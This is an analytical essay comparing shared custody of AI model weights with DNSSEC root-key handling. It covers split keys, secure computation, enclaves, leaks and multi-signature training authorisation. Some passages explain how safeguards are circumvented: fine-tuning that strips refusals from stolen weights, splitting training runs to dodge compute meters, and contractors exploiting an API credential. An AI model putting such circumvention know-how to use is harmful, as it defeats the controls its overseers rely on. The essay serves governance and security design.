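Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, a terabyte in total. (Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte".) The operator encrypts the file with a 256-bit key, the keyholders receive shares of that key, and the operator deletes the original. When the operator wants to run the model, enough keyholders send their shares to a machine that rebuilds the key, decrypts the file, and distributes the weights across the memory of several AI chips, since one chip is usually too small to hold them all. The chips then process requests until somebody switches them off or something breaks.

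| Stage | Where the weights are | What the keyholders can do with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | On disk, unreadable without the key | Withhold it |
| Key release | Still on disk, while a machine receives the key | Withhold it, or choose which machine gets it |
| Loading | On their way into the chips' memory, now readable | Nothing |
| Serving | In that memory, where the chips read them constantly | Nothing |
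| Restart | Gone from memory, still on disk | Withhold it again, unless the operator has kept a copy |

The quorum controls only whether the weights can be loaded. Once the weights are in memory, the operator no longer needs the key, so the keyholders cannot block a particular user or task. If the operator copies the decrypted weights to another disk, the keyholders cannot block the next restart either.

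Better cryptography for the key does not solve this. Even if the keyholders decrypt the file together without assembling the key, as the IACR's trustees do with a tally, they still produce a readable file. Unlike a signing key, a decryption key exposes everything it protects the first time anyone uses it.

The two jobs also differ in scale. A terabyte of weights is over 400 million times as much data as the signatures from a normal root ceremony, and the chips have to read it repeatedly. At ten full reads a second, a modest speed, one server would read its copy about 80 million times in a quarter. A large service runs many such servers, so no group of witnesses could watch every read.

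Model weights are slower to steal than the root's private key because they are much larger. The key would fit in a text message, while a terabyte of weights takes about nine days to send at ten megabits per second. Anthropic therefore limits the outward flow of data from the environments where its weights reside, and hopes eventually to make the limits so low that it would very probably detect a thief before the copy was complete. Unlike a split key, such a limit still protects the weights while the model runs.

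A thief can also use a model without obtaining its weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in April 2026 to obtain a key to Anthropic's API, which gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. They never accessed the weights, so dividing the decryption key among nine governments would not have stopped them.

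### Who approves a restart

The keyholders regain control only when a server restarts, so it matters how often restarts happen and who approves them. If a service has 1,000 servers and each restarts once every 30 days because of a fault or an update, about 33 restart each day. If the keyholders met once a day to approve restarts, a server would wait 12 hours on average, and about 1.6% of the fleet would be idle at any time, which an operator could tolerate.

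At each daily meeting, the keyholders would see 33 nearly identical requests, with no evidence about what each server would do afterwards, and they would probably soon approve them without checking. Emergencies would be worse, because after a power failure every server in a data centre needs the key at once. If each of the nine founding members has an even chance of being reachable within the hour, at least six of them will be available only about 25% of the time.

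The operator could avoid this by keeping the rebuilt key available, but the quorum's consent would then be permanent. The other solution is to automate the release. A key server holds the key, or collects the shares from the members' computers, and sends the key to any machine that meets a written policy. The policy might list approved software and chip types, permitted locations and a maximum number of machines.

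Whoever writes that policy then holds the power. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can add one that saves the weights to an ordinary disk, and the key server will release the key to it without anyone breaking a rule. MacAskill's plan would make it easy to give one country this power by mistake, because it leaves most decisions to a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. If changing the server software counts as an ordinary decision, the United States controls the key in practice, even though it holds only one share in nine.

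The sensible remedy is to require the same quorum for policy changes as for the key itself. This resembles the division of labour between the root ceremony and Verisign, but the keyholders would have a harder job than comparing a hash and some dates. A matching hash shows that the server software is the version somebody reviewed, but the reviewer may have overlooked a way to export the weights. If the operator updates its software weekly, the keyholders must also hold 52 sessions a year instead of four, or let someone else approve the small changes.

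### Splitting the model itself

Keyholders would have a continuing say if the model could not run without them. The simplest way to do this is to give each party some of the model's layers. The first party processes the user's input with its layers and sends the resulting numbers to the second, which continues with its own, and so on until the last party produces the answer. Any party can stop the model by refusing to run its layers.

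In 2018, Miljan Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, studied splitting a network's layers among several parties in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*. They proposed it because the cryptographic alternatives were then far too slow for training large networks. Its security depends on how much training a party with only some of the layers would need to replace the rest, a task they called model completion. They removed parts of trained image-recognition and video-game-playing networks and measured how much training it took to recover the original performance. Completion was harder for the game-playing networks, and its difficulty depended more on which layers were missing than on how many parameters they contained. They concluded that splitting might work in some settings where training is very expensive.

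This is a much weaker guarantee than Shamir's, because each party can read its own layers and can replace the missing ones if it has enough money. In a live service, a party would also see the missing layers' inputs and outputs for every request, which are excellent examples for training a substitute. The experiments did not cover today's language models, so they provide little evidence of what a substitute would cost now.

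Basic splitting also requires every party to take part, so the loss of one can block the rest, as happened at the IACR. It is slow over long distances because a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every party's layers. With nine countries and 50 milliseconds for each hand-over, a token takes 0.45 seconds and a thousand-token answer takes seven and a half minutes. The parties can process many users' requests together, so the total output might still be respectable, but few users would wait that long.

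### Computing on weights that nobody can read

Secret sharing can do better than splitting by layers, because the parties can compute with shares that look like random numbers to each of them. Suppose a weight is 7 and two parties hold the shares 3 and 4. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, they compute 6 and 8 separately, and the results add up to 14. (As before, real systems do this modulo a large number.)

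This is easy only while both parties may know the input. Inside a network, a layer's input is the previous layer's output, which must also stay secret. A layer's main operation is y = Wx, where W is a table of weights. Anyone who sees enough different inputs x and their outputs y can solve for W, so revealing the intermediate results would eventually reveal the weights.

The parties therefore need to multiply two numbers that neither of them knows. The cryptographer Donald Beaver published the standard trick in 1991. In advance, the parties receive shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. Let these be 4, 5 and 20. To multiply the input x = 2 by the weight w = 7, they reveal only the differences x − a = −2 and w − b = 2, which say nothing about x and w because a and b are random. Then

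xw = c + a(w − b) + b(x − a) + (x − a)(w − b) = 20 + 8 − 10 − 4 = 14.

Each party can compute its share of this sum from its own shares of a, b and c. The parties never reconstruct the weight, and they reconstruct the result only if they choose to combine their shares of it. If too many of them withdraw, the model stops at the next multiplication. The keyholders can therefore stop the model while it is in use, which a split decryption key does not let them do.

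The drawback is that the parties must exchange messages for every hidden multiplication, although one exchange can cover all the multiplications in a step. Some operations, such as checking whether a number is positive, need several exchanges. In 2023, Ye Dong and colleagues reported in *PUMA* that three parties took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, a small language model that a single graphics processor can run at dozens of tokens a second. A year later, Kanav Gupta and colleagues ran one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model in under a minute with *SIGMA*, which uses graphics processors and prepares much of the work beforehand. Newer hardware and methods have probably reduced both times.

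Faster chips cannot remove the delay from sending messages between distant parties. A model with 80 layers and ten exchanges per layer needs 800 exchanges for each token. If the parties are in different countries and each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, each token takes 40 seconds, even if the computation takes no time. Putting all the machines in one building would nearly eliminate the delay, but whoever controls the building could then seize enough shares to rebuild the weights, which MacAskill's plan is supposed to prevent.

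Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages by letting one machine compute directly on encrypted weights. The machine produces an encrypted answer, which the keyholders then decrypt together. In principle this comes closest to how the root key is handled, because the weights stay encrypted and only the results are revealed. A quorum would also have to consent to every answer. But the calculations typically take thousands of times more computation than ordinary ones. For now, the method makes more sense for small models, or for rare and important questions, than for a service that answers millions of people.

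### Enclaves and continuing approval

Enclaves are much faster because the chip computes on unencrypted numbers. The keyholders release the decryption key only after attestation, a signed report from the hardware that proves what software it is running. The software can then keep checking for permission after the weights have arrived.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the start-up Mithril Security have built a small working example. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents it as a way for a custodian to lend a model to a borrower, who runs it on their own premises but must not obtain the weights. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* gives the steps:

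1. The custodian sends the borrower a server with an Intel processor that has an enclave. The server has no model on it yet.
2. The custodian starts a server of its own and sets how many requests the borrower's users may make.
3. The borrower's server sends an attestation report. The custodian checks that the right program is running and that the hardware isolates its memory.
4. The two servers agree on an encryption key that, on the borrower's side, only the enclave has. The custodian sends the model.
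5. Before each request, the program in the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some allowance left. If not, it refuses until the custodian grants more.
6. If the custodian shuts down its server, every further request fails.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small medical model. It shows that keyholders can keep control of a model after it is loaded, because the weights on the borrower's machine are useless without the custodian's continuing cooperation. The prototype has only one custodian, so it tested continuing control but not shared control.

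Extending it to a quorum would be fairly simple in principle. Each of the nine founding members could run an approval server, and the program in the enclave would answer only with fresh permission from six of them. The servers would have to respond automatically, but each government could write its own rules and change them without asking the others, so no single party would have to control the rules. Any four could stop the model by withdrawing permission. Separate rules would also protect against a mistake in one set, as long as the governments did not all copy the same text.

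The prototype only counts requests, so its approval servers can limit how much the borrower uses the model but not what the borrower uses it for. The system OpenMined proposes would need to judge the purpose of each request. Either nine governments would have to see what users are asking, or the reviewing software would have to run inside the enclave and all nine would have to be persuaded to trust it.

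The Future of Life Institute cautioned that the prototype might not be ready for deployment, because it ran on general-purpose Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. Speed is now a smaller problem than the attacks. Nvidia's H100 chips already had the necessary features in 2023, and OpenMined says that enclaves on graphics processors perform comparably to ordinary chips.

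In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights. Keyholders would need a similar check, because an operator could otherwise get their consent for one model and quietly run another. Anthropic also plans to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Both measures protect the company's own systems without giving outsiders a vote.

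The security of an enclave depends on its hardware. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the attestation reports, so someone who stole or misused the manufacturer's keys could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave and receive the weights. People with physical access to a machine have also repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, recommends enclaves as one of several layers of protection, under an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that seems the right amount of trust to place in them.

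If each of nine keyholders has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker gets six of them is about one in 870,000. If there is also a 1% chance that someone defeats the enclave, the formula for shared faults gives a total risk of about 1%, nearly nine thousand times higher. In MacAskill's plan, half of the machines would be on American soil, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is an American company. The United States, the country the split key is meant to restrain, would therefore be best placed to get around it.

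## Why a leaked model cannot be revoked like a key

If someone breaches an HSM and steals the DNSSEC root key, ICANN can recover, slowly and imperfectly, because the key is useful only as long as other people's software accepts its signatures. Stolen model weights cannot be revoked this way because they work for whoever has a readable copy. An attacker may get such a copy by breaching an enclave or persuading an employee to copy a file.

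### How trust passes from one root key to the next

A resolver needs some reason to believe that a new root key is genuine. Most resolvers use the method of StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, an internet standard usually known by its number, RFC 5011. It relies on the old key to authenticate the new one:

1. ICANN generates the new key at a ceremony and installs it at both sites.
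2. Verisign adds the new public key to the root zone's key set, which the old key still signs.
3. A resolver that sees the new key under a valid signature waits 30 days. If the key is still there afterwards, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors.
4. On a date announced in advance, the new key takes over the signing.
5. The old key signs a version of the key set in which its own entry carries a revocation mark. Any resolver that follows the standard and sees this mark stops trusting the old key permanently.
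6. Verisign removes the old key from the zone, and ICANN destroys the private half.

The waiting period protects against a thief who has stolen a current key and uses it to introduce another. A resolver restarts its 30-day clock whenever it sees a validly signed key set without the new key. Genuine key sets do not contain the thief's key, so one genuine reply during the month is enough to stop the thief. Resolvers must check at least every 15 days, every half of the time they may store the key set, or every half of its signature's remaining life, whichever is shortest. They may store the root's key set for two days, so they check at least daily. A thief with a 90% chance of replacing each reply would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of replacing 30 in a row. A thief who controls a victim's whole connection could still do it, and StJohns acknowledges that such an attacker could also hide a revocation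 from the victim's resolver.

The revocation mark counts only if the key being revoked has signed it. Otherwise, a thief with one of two trusted keys could revoke the other and lock out the rightful owner. ICANN can therefore revoke a stolen key, since it still has its own copy, but not a key it has lost altogether.

Under IANA's policy, staff keep a superseded private key for 30 days, destroy it at the next ceremony at each site, and never archive it. By then, resolvers that have processed the revocation would reject the key's signatures anyway, so their safety does not depend on the key being destroyed.

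### The replacements of 2018 and 2026

ICANN has done this twice. The dates come mainly from IANA's schedule.

| Stage | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN generates the new key | October 2016 | April 2024 |
| The new key appears in the root zone | July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers begin to trust it | August 2017 | 10 February 2025 |
| It takes over the signing | 11 October 2018 | 11 October 2026 |
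| The old key is revoked | 11 January 2019 | due 11 January 2027 |
| The old key leaves the root zone | 22 March 2019 | due 22 March 2027 |

The first switch was planned for October 2017. Some resolvers had recently begun to report which root keys they trusted, but the reports were confusing. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, some of these reports listed keys that had never been used for the root, and others contradicted one another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the switch for a year and used the time to contact software developers and operators who seemed unprepared. The switch went well when it happened. APNIC Labs quotes ICANN as having heard of only two internet providers with outages that might have been connected to it.

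ICANN reported on 15 October 2026 that the second switch had also gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that a year-old ASUS home router with the latest official firmware trusted only the old root key. The day after the switch, Reddit's main page loaded but its images did not, because the router rejected valid answers for the servers that host them. ASUS had released that firmware on 31 August, nearly 20 months after the new key appeared in the root zone. The German newsletter Domain Brief, in *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, reported no known major outages but mentioned an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed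 domains, so emails went undelivered.

These failures are annoying but easy to notice. The opposite failure, in which a resolver learns the new key but never drops the old one, causes no symptoms. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the resolvers that report their keys still list the first root key, more than seven years after its revocation. ICANN has presumably destroyed every copy of that key, so this does no harm. If a thief had kept one, those resolvers might still accept signatures made with it.

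### Two thefts, day by day

Suppose one thief copies the root key on the same day that another starts sending out a terabyte of model weights at ten megabits per second. ICANN and the AI company each discover their theft on day 10. The left-hand column uses the latest dates allowed by IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), and the right-hand column describes what a competent thief could do.

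| Day | Stolen root key | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The thief has the whole key and can forge answers for victims whose traffic they can intercept | The thief has a small fraction of the file |
| 9 | The same | The last of the file arrives |
| 10 | ICANN discovers the theft and assesses it | The company discovers the theft, closes the gap and changes its passwords |
| 12 | ICANN warns the public and publishes an interim trust anchor | The thief is running the model without the company's filters or monitoring |
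| 42 | The 30 days' notice ends; a new key can take over, with the stolen key marked as revoked | The thief has retrained the model not to refuse requests, and may have passed on copies |
| 100 | ICANN has held a ceremony to create a permanent replacement | The model works as well as it did on day 12 |

For the first nine days, the company is in a better position than ICANN, because it can still cut the connection before the copy is complete. After that, it can investigate, sue and warn people, but none of this stops the copy from working.

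ICANN's remedy also has a gap. The automatic method works only if resolvers trust at least one key that the thief does not have. If all of the trusted keys are stolen, StJohns notes, operators must update every resolver by some other means. Once the old root key is revoked in January 2027, up-to-date resolvers will trust only one root key until ICANN introduces the next. If that key were stolen during that period, the repair would depend on software updates and manual work, which failed to get the new key to the ASUS router in 21 months.

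Replacing the root key limits the damage even from an unnoticed theft. If someone secretly copied the key that went into service in 2018, the copy will become useless in January against every resolver that processes the revocation. ICANN aims to replace the key every three years, so an undetected thief normally has a few years at most. A stolen, unencrypted copy of an AI model's weights, by contrast, would keep working even if the company re-encrypted its own copy every night.

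Revoking a stolen DNSSEC key works because a forged DNS answer does harm only if a resolver accepts it, and the resolver's owner wants to reject forgeries. Someone who steals a model can run it with electricity and chips they control, and has no reason to obey a revocation notice.

Access to a model through its developer's servers is closer to the root key, because the developer can revoke it. The contractors who got into Anthropic's API in April 2026 used a credential that worked only if Anthropic's servers accepted it, so the company could end their access by refusing the credential.

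### What a new encryption key protects

Changing a model file's encryption key does less than replacing the DNSSEC root key. It protects the company's own file from someone who has learned the old key but has not yet copied the file, but the old key still opens any copy taken before the change.

Suppose a thief has the encrypted weights and four of the nine key shares under MacAskill's proposed 6-of-9 rule. If the company encrypts its own file under a new key and deals nine new shares, the thief's file is unchanged, and two more of the old shares would still open it. The other five members can prevent this by destroying their old shares. If at least four of them do, the thief can never have more than five shares, and the file stays unreadable. If two keep theirs, perhaps in a forgotten backup, the thief could still steal or buy them years later.

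Shared custody allows a kind of revocation as long as every copy outside the company's control is encrypted and fewer than six old shares can still be found. Once an unencrypted copy leaks, revocation is no longer possible. Shareholders also can't prove that they have destroyed a share, because an empty safe doesn't rule out a photocopy.

### Leaks and open releases so far

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them publicly online, and within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta's takedown requests removed some copies, but the weights remained easy to find. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, and copies stayed in circulation.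 The Mistral leak came from someone with legitimate access, and the LLaMA leak probably did too. A quorum that had approved those users would not have prevented either leak.

Deliberate releases provide more evidence, since anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, says that such releases "come with no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). People can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data, and users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

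Özcan and colleagues also observed in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though the models were weaker then than they are today. Their observation does show that an irreversible leak need not be disastrous. The harm depends on what the model can do that people could not already do without it, and on how many copies the thief can run. Three common replies to the worry about leaks concern these two factors.

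### Better models will come along

A stolen model gives a thief less of an advantage as similar models become freely available. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind. On that view, a thief gains perhaps a year's head start, and the developer's loss is mainly commercial.

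The head start varies a great deal with the thief's budget. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months since 2012, thanks to better methods. If a model costs C to train today and a group can afford only b, the group must wait about

8 × log₂(C/b) months

before it can train an equally good one, leaving aside cheaper chips. For a model that costs $1 billion, a government with $500 million would wait eight months. A group with $10 million would wait about 53 months. Theft therefore saves a rich rival less than a year and a small group more than four years, unless somebody publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

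That last condition weakens this reply as a defense of shared custody, because the reply works best for models that hardly need a quorum. Open models catch up because companies release them. If governments agreed to keep models with some dangerous ability under shared keys, and succeeded, no comparable model would become public and a leaked copy would keep its advantage.

A leaked model also keeps its abilities when better models appear. If it can help someone make a pathogen in 2027, it can still do so in 2030. Defences may improve, however. A model that finds flaws in software is much less useful to an attacker once defenders have used a similar model to find and fix the same flaws. Vaccines and screening of DNA orders take longer to put in place, and defenders may not know which abilities they need to prepare for.

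### Large models need scarce hardware

A thief needs hardware to run the model. A terabyte of weights fits, with a little room to spare, in one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. A three-terabyte model would need three such servers. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of a whole one halves the memory needed, usually with some loss of quality. The thief could rent such servers by the hour, though the cloud provider might notice what they are doing.

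A criminal group can use a stolen model with little hardware, but only on a small scale. Getting a few hundred good answers about a weapon takes one server and a few days, while running 100,000 copies to do hacking or research takes a large data centre, which few organisations have.

The need for scarce hardware would not stop the United States, the thief that MacAskill's plan is mainly meant to guard against, because it would already have that hardware in its own data centres.

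The cost of running a model with a given ability is falling, but much of the drop comes from new, smaller models that match older, larger ones. That doesn't directly help a thief, whose stolen file remains a terabyte and becomes cheaper to run only as chips and software improve. But the thief can also use the stolen model's answers to train a smaller model that runs on much less hardware. This smaller model may be worse overall but still good enough at the one task the thief cares about.

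### Chips that refuse unlicensed weights

A future AI chip might check for a signed licence before running a model. This is the most promising of the three replies, because the thief would need the chip to accept the licence, just as someone who steals a DNSSEC key needs resolvers to accept its signatures. The licensing authority could then refuse to renew the licence.

A list of stolen models that chips must reject would be too easy to evade. The obvious way to identify a model is by the hash of its weights, but changing a single weight changes the hash. To block stolen models, chips would instead have to refuse every model without a licence, including harmless ones that people had trained themselves. This would be far more intrusive than DNSSEC, since resolvers still accept unsigned domains.

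Chips without the check would also remain in use for years. Suppose there are five million of them when the rule takes effect and 99% are eventually scrapped. The remaining 50,000 would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, and the thief from the previous example needs only one server. An outdated DNSSEC resolver endangers mainly its own users, and its owner wants to fix it, whereas a thief would seek out an outdated chip and maintain it. Licensed chips might therefore make it hard to run a stolen model on a large scale within a decade or so, but they would do little about small-scale use and nothing about models stolen before the old chips wear out.

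### What keyholders must secure before a release

All three replies reduce the harm from a leak, but none retrieves the leaked weights. Keyholders who want binding conditions must therefore get them before they first release the decryption key, while they can still refuse.

Custody has to begin before the model is finished. Developers save intermediate copies of the weights throughout training, and the last few are nearly as good as the final model. If the keyholders take custody only at the end, they have to trust the developer's word that it has deleted every other copy. IANA's controls on the root key also begin before it enters service. If staff lose track of a card or backup device while distributing a new key, they must treat the key as compromised and may not put it into service. ICANN can follow this rule because replacing a key is inexpensive. It abandoned a key generated in April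 2023 because the HSMs were going out of support. Developers will be reluctant to delete a billion-dollar model because a disk was missing for an afternoon, so the parties should agree beforehand which lapses would disqualify a model and who decides.

The keyholders should also agree on a fixed number of sites where the weights may run. If each site has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking them, two sites running for three years have a 6% chance of at least one leak, and twenty sites have a 45% chance. Closing eighteen of the twenty sites later would lower the risk of new leaks, but it wouldn't recover any copy that had already leaked. Their agreement also needs to cover the approved software and the limits on outgoing data.

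Testers should assume that the model will leak. A developer's usual tests may show that the model refuses dangerous requests, but a thief will train it to stop refusing. Before they consent, keyholders need to know what the model can do after someone competent has tried to remove its safeguards. If the results are alarming, the model's good behaviour in the developer's own service does not justify putting the weights in more places.

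The agreement should also include a duty to report suspected thefts. ICANN commits to telling the public within 48 hours if the root key is compromised, so that operators can replace it. A similar deadline for model weights would instead give other people time to fix vulnerable software or watch for particular attacks. Companies have strong reasons to delay such an announcement, so the keyholders should not leave the timing to them.

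A developer can first offer a model through its own servers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Placing the weights on customers' machines is harder to undo, and publishing them is permanent. A simple majority may be enough to approve access through the developer's servers, but publication should require the largest quorum the group ever uses, because no later vote can reverse it.

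## Requiring several signatures to start a training run

Keyholders who take custody of a finished model have to trust that nobody kept an earlier copy. They would rely less on that trust if they could decide beforehand whether to allow the model to be trained. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and some researchers have proposed that the chips themselves should block very large runs until several parties have signed an authorisation.

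### From nuclear weapons to AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) proposed dividing control of the "start switch" for large training runs among several parties, such as government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Chips would process a large workload only if all the parties had signed it. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. The paper's 19 authors disagreed about which of its proposals, if any, were desirable. One concern was that every signatory could veto technical progress.

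One cited precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that several authorised people must take part in opening. It shows that a state may want a technical lock on its most dangerous equipment even when it can already give orders to everyone who handles it. The comparison is otherwise loose. The people who unlock a weapon normally serve one government, which owns the weapon and wants the lock to work. The signatories of a training run would represent different governments or organisations, and the chips would belong to a developer with a strong interest in getting round the lock. A training run also lasts for months, so the lock has to keep checking that the chips are doing the job the signatories approved.

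Haydn Belfield, one of the 19, later included the idea in a proposed treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if they regulated the largest training runs and accepted international monitoring. The agreement would start with a registry of chips, followed by audits. In a third phase, manufacturers would have to build in security features, which could include multiparty control. Belfield likens multiparty control to distributing a veto, and adds that it would discourage smuggling because a smuggled chip would be useless without the signatures.

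Belfield also suggests that national regulators could eventually approve large runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. This would not need special hardware, but a developer willing to break the law could start a run without approval, which a lock on the chips is meant to prevent.

### Rules that several governments sign

A chip can enforce approvals only if it contains something its owner cannot reprogram. The most detailed designs are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a concept David Dalrymple originated. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a guarantee processor, a small protected computer that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and checks how people use the chip. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the processor's rules. In an earlier design note,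 the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), instructions must pass through the protected processor before reaching the main one.

In these designs, governments mainly sign rules that apply to every job, whereas Sastry and colleagues have them sign individual jobs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest requiring a small group of major states or blocs to agree unanimously to any rule change. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip without a current version would lock. If the group could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one.

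One state's refusal would then leave the old rules in force and the chips working. If every state must sign each training run, one refusal stops that run. The two methods can be combined, since one rule that Aarne and Petrie consider would block large training runs without specific authorisation. Governments could sign that rule quarterly, about as often as the root key ceremonies take place, and sign a separate authorisation for each large run.

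Extra signatures do not protect against a hidden flaw in the device that checks them. To address this between states that distrust one another, Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every job would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor, the enclosure, and the mechanism that compares the outputs.

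Aarne and Petrie are not convinced that chips should enforce an agreement. If one state secretly found a way around the locks, its rivals' chips would still be locked when they discovered the breach, and the cheating state would extend its lead while they worked out how to unlock them. If the hardware only reported what each state was doing, the others could abandon the agreement the same day, so there would be less to gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, unless a short burst of forbidden activity could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage. Requiring several signatures to start a run is therefore easiest to justify when a single run could be disastrous.

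### One authorisation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run will take about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that five governments hold signing keys, and that any run above 10²⁶ operations needs signatures from four of them. Nobody has built such a system, so the steps below combine features of several designs, chiefly the one in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

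1. The developer writes a description of the run, a page or two long. It asks for 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, which leaves a margin of about 10%.
2. The developer's software hashes each large file, such as the training data and the list of chips, and puts the hashes in the description. It then hashes the description itself. A single 32-byte value now identifies everything in the plan.
3. Each government studies the plan and the supporting evidence, recomputes the hash on its own equipment, and signs it with a key that it keeps in an HSM.
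4. The developer sends the description and the signatures to the guarantee processor beside every chip. Each processor checks the hash and the dates, looks for its own chip on the list, and counts the valid signatures. It ignores unknown signatories and counts nobody twice.
5. The guarantee processors exchange encryption keys so that only the listed chips can read one another's data.
6. Training begins. The processors check that the code matches the approved version and count the operations.
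7. When the run reaches its budget or its end date, the processors stop it. To continue, the developer needs a new authorisation.

Petrie and Aarne wrote the signature check in step 4 for changes to the rules, but it would work equally well for individual training runs. Because the governments sign separately, anyone can see afterwards which of them approved, which a threshold signature would hide. But every chip has to store five public keys and be updated whenever one is replaced.

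The encryption in step 5 takes little computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 3% of the chips' computing power, and dedicated circuits could do the work instead.

### What the signatures have to cover

An authorisation restricts only what it specifies about the run. Three of the items below come from the chip licences described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025): a work allowance, the chip's identity, and a serial number that rises with each licence.

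| What the authorisation specifies | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Continue training an existing large model and count only the new operations |
| Code | Get one training method approved and use another |
| Data | Add material that the signatories wanted to leave out |
| Computing budget | Carry on training past the approved size |
| Chips | Use the same authorisation on a second cluster |
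| Start and end dates | Keep the authorisation until circumstances have changed |
| Serial number | Use the same authorisation twice |

Code and data are the hardest to specify in advance. Engineers fix bugs during a run, and each fix changes the hash. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, which means much of the data does not exist when the governments sign. Petrie and Aarne point out that developers cannot fully describe some models' computations in advance, because the parts of the model that are used are determined only as it runs. The governments would have to approve the program that generates the data and a procedure for making small changes to the code. A strict procedure would require the governments' approval every week, but a loose one could let a developer make a large change without it.

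The alternative is to log each operation as it happens and check the log against the rules. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce roughly 10 kilobytes of log data a second. With 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte a second, or nearly eight million gigabytes over the 90 days, so the guarantee processors would have to share the checking. Petrie and Aarne consider automatic checks of this kind the most valuable research goal, but think they need significant work first.

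A hash shows that two files are identical but not what they contain, so the governments need some other way to learn whether a dataset includes, for instance, instructions for making pathogens. Even a complete description of the inputs doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do, so the governments would have to decide whether to sign based on a forecast. As Belfield notes, people often discover a system's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it, which is why regulators use computing power as a rough proxy for those abilities.

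### Counting operations across many chips

The computing budget needs a reliable meter, but one is hard to build because chips that exchange results can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs another 1,000 and returns its result with a reported total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations, although the chips performed only 3,000.

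Petrie and Aarne's solution is for each guarantee processor to keep a list of every chip that contributed to its data, with the highest count it has seen for each. Chip A's list has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. The processors send their lists along with the data. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange during training.

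A developer could still cheat by stopping just under the 10²⁶-operation limit, saving the partly trained model, and loading it into a new job as though it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne offer two defences. An auditor could inspect the incoming data and sign its hash, or the processors could accept large files only if somebody had registered their hashes some months before. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a run of 10²⁷ operations done in instalments would take at least 30 months. The delay would also inconvenience honest developers who want to use new data.

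### One approval or several

If the governments sign only once, they must decide when they know least about the model. They could instead release the computing budget in instalments and test the model before each one. This would require no new features in the guarantee processors, because each instalment is a smaller authorisation that names the latest saved weights as its starting point.

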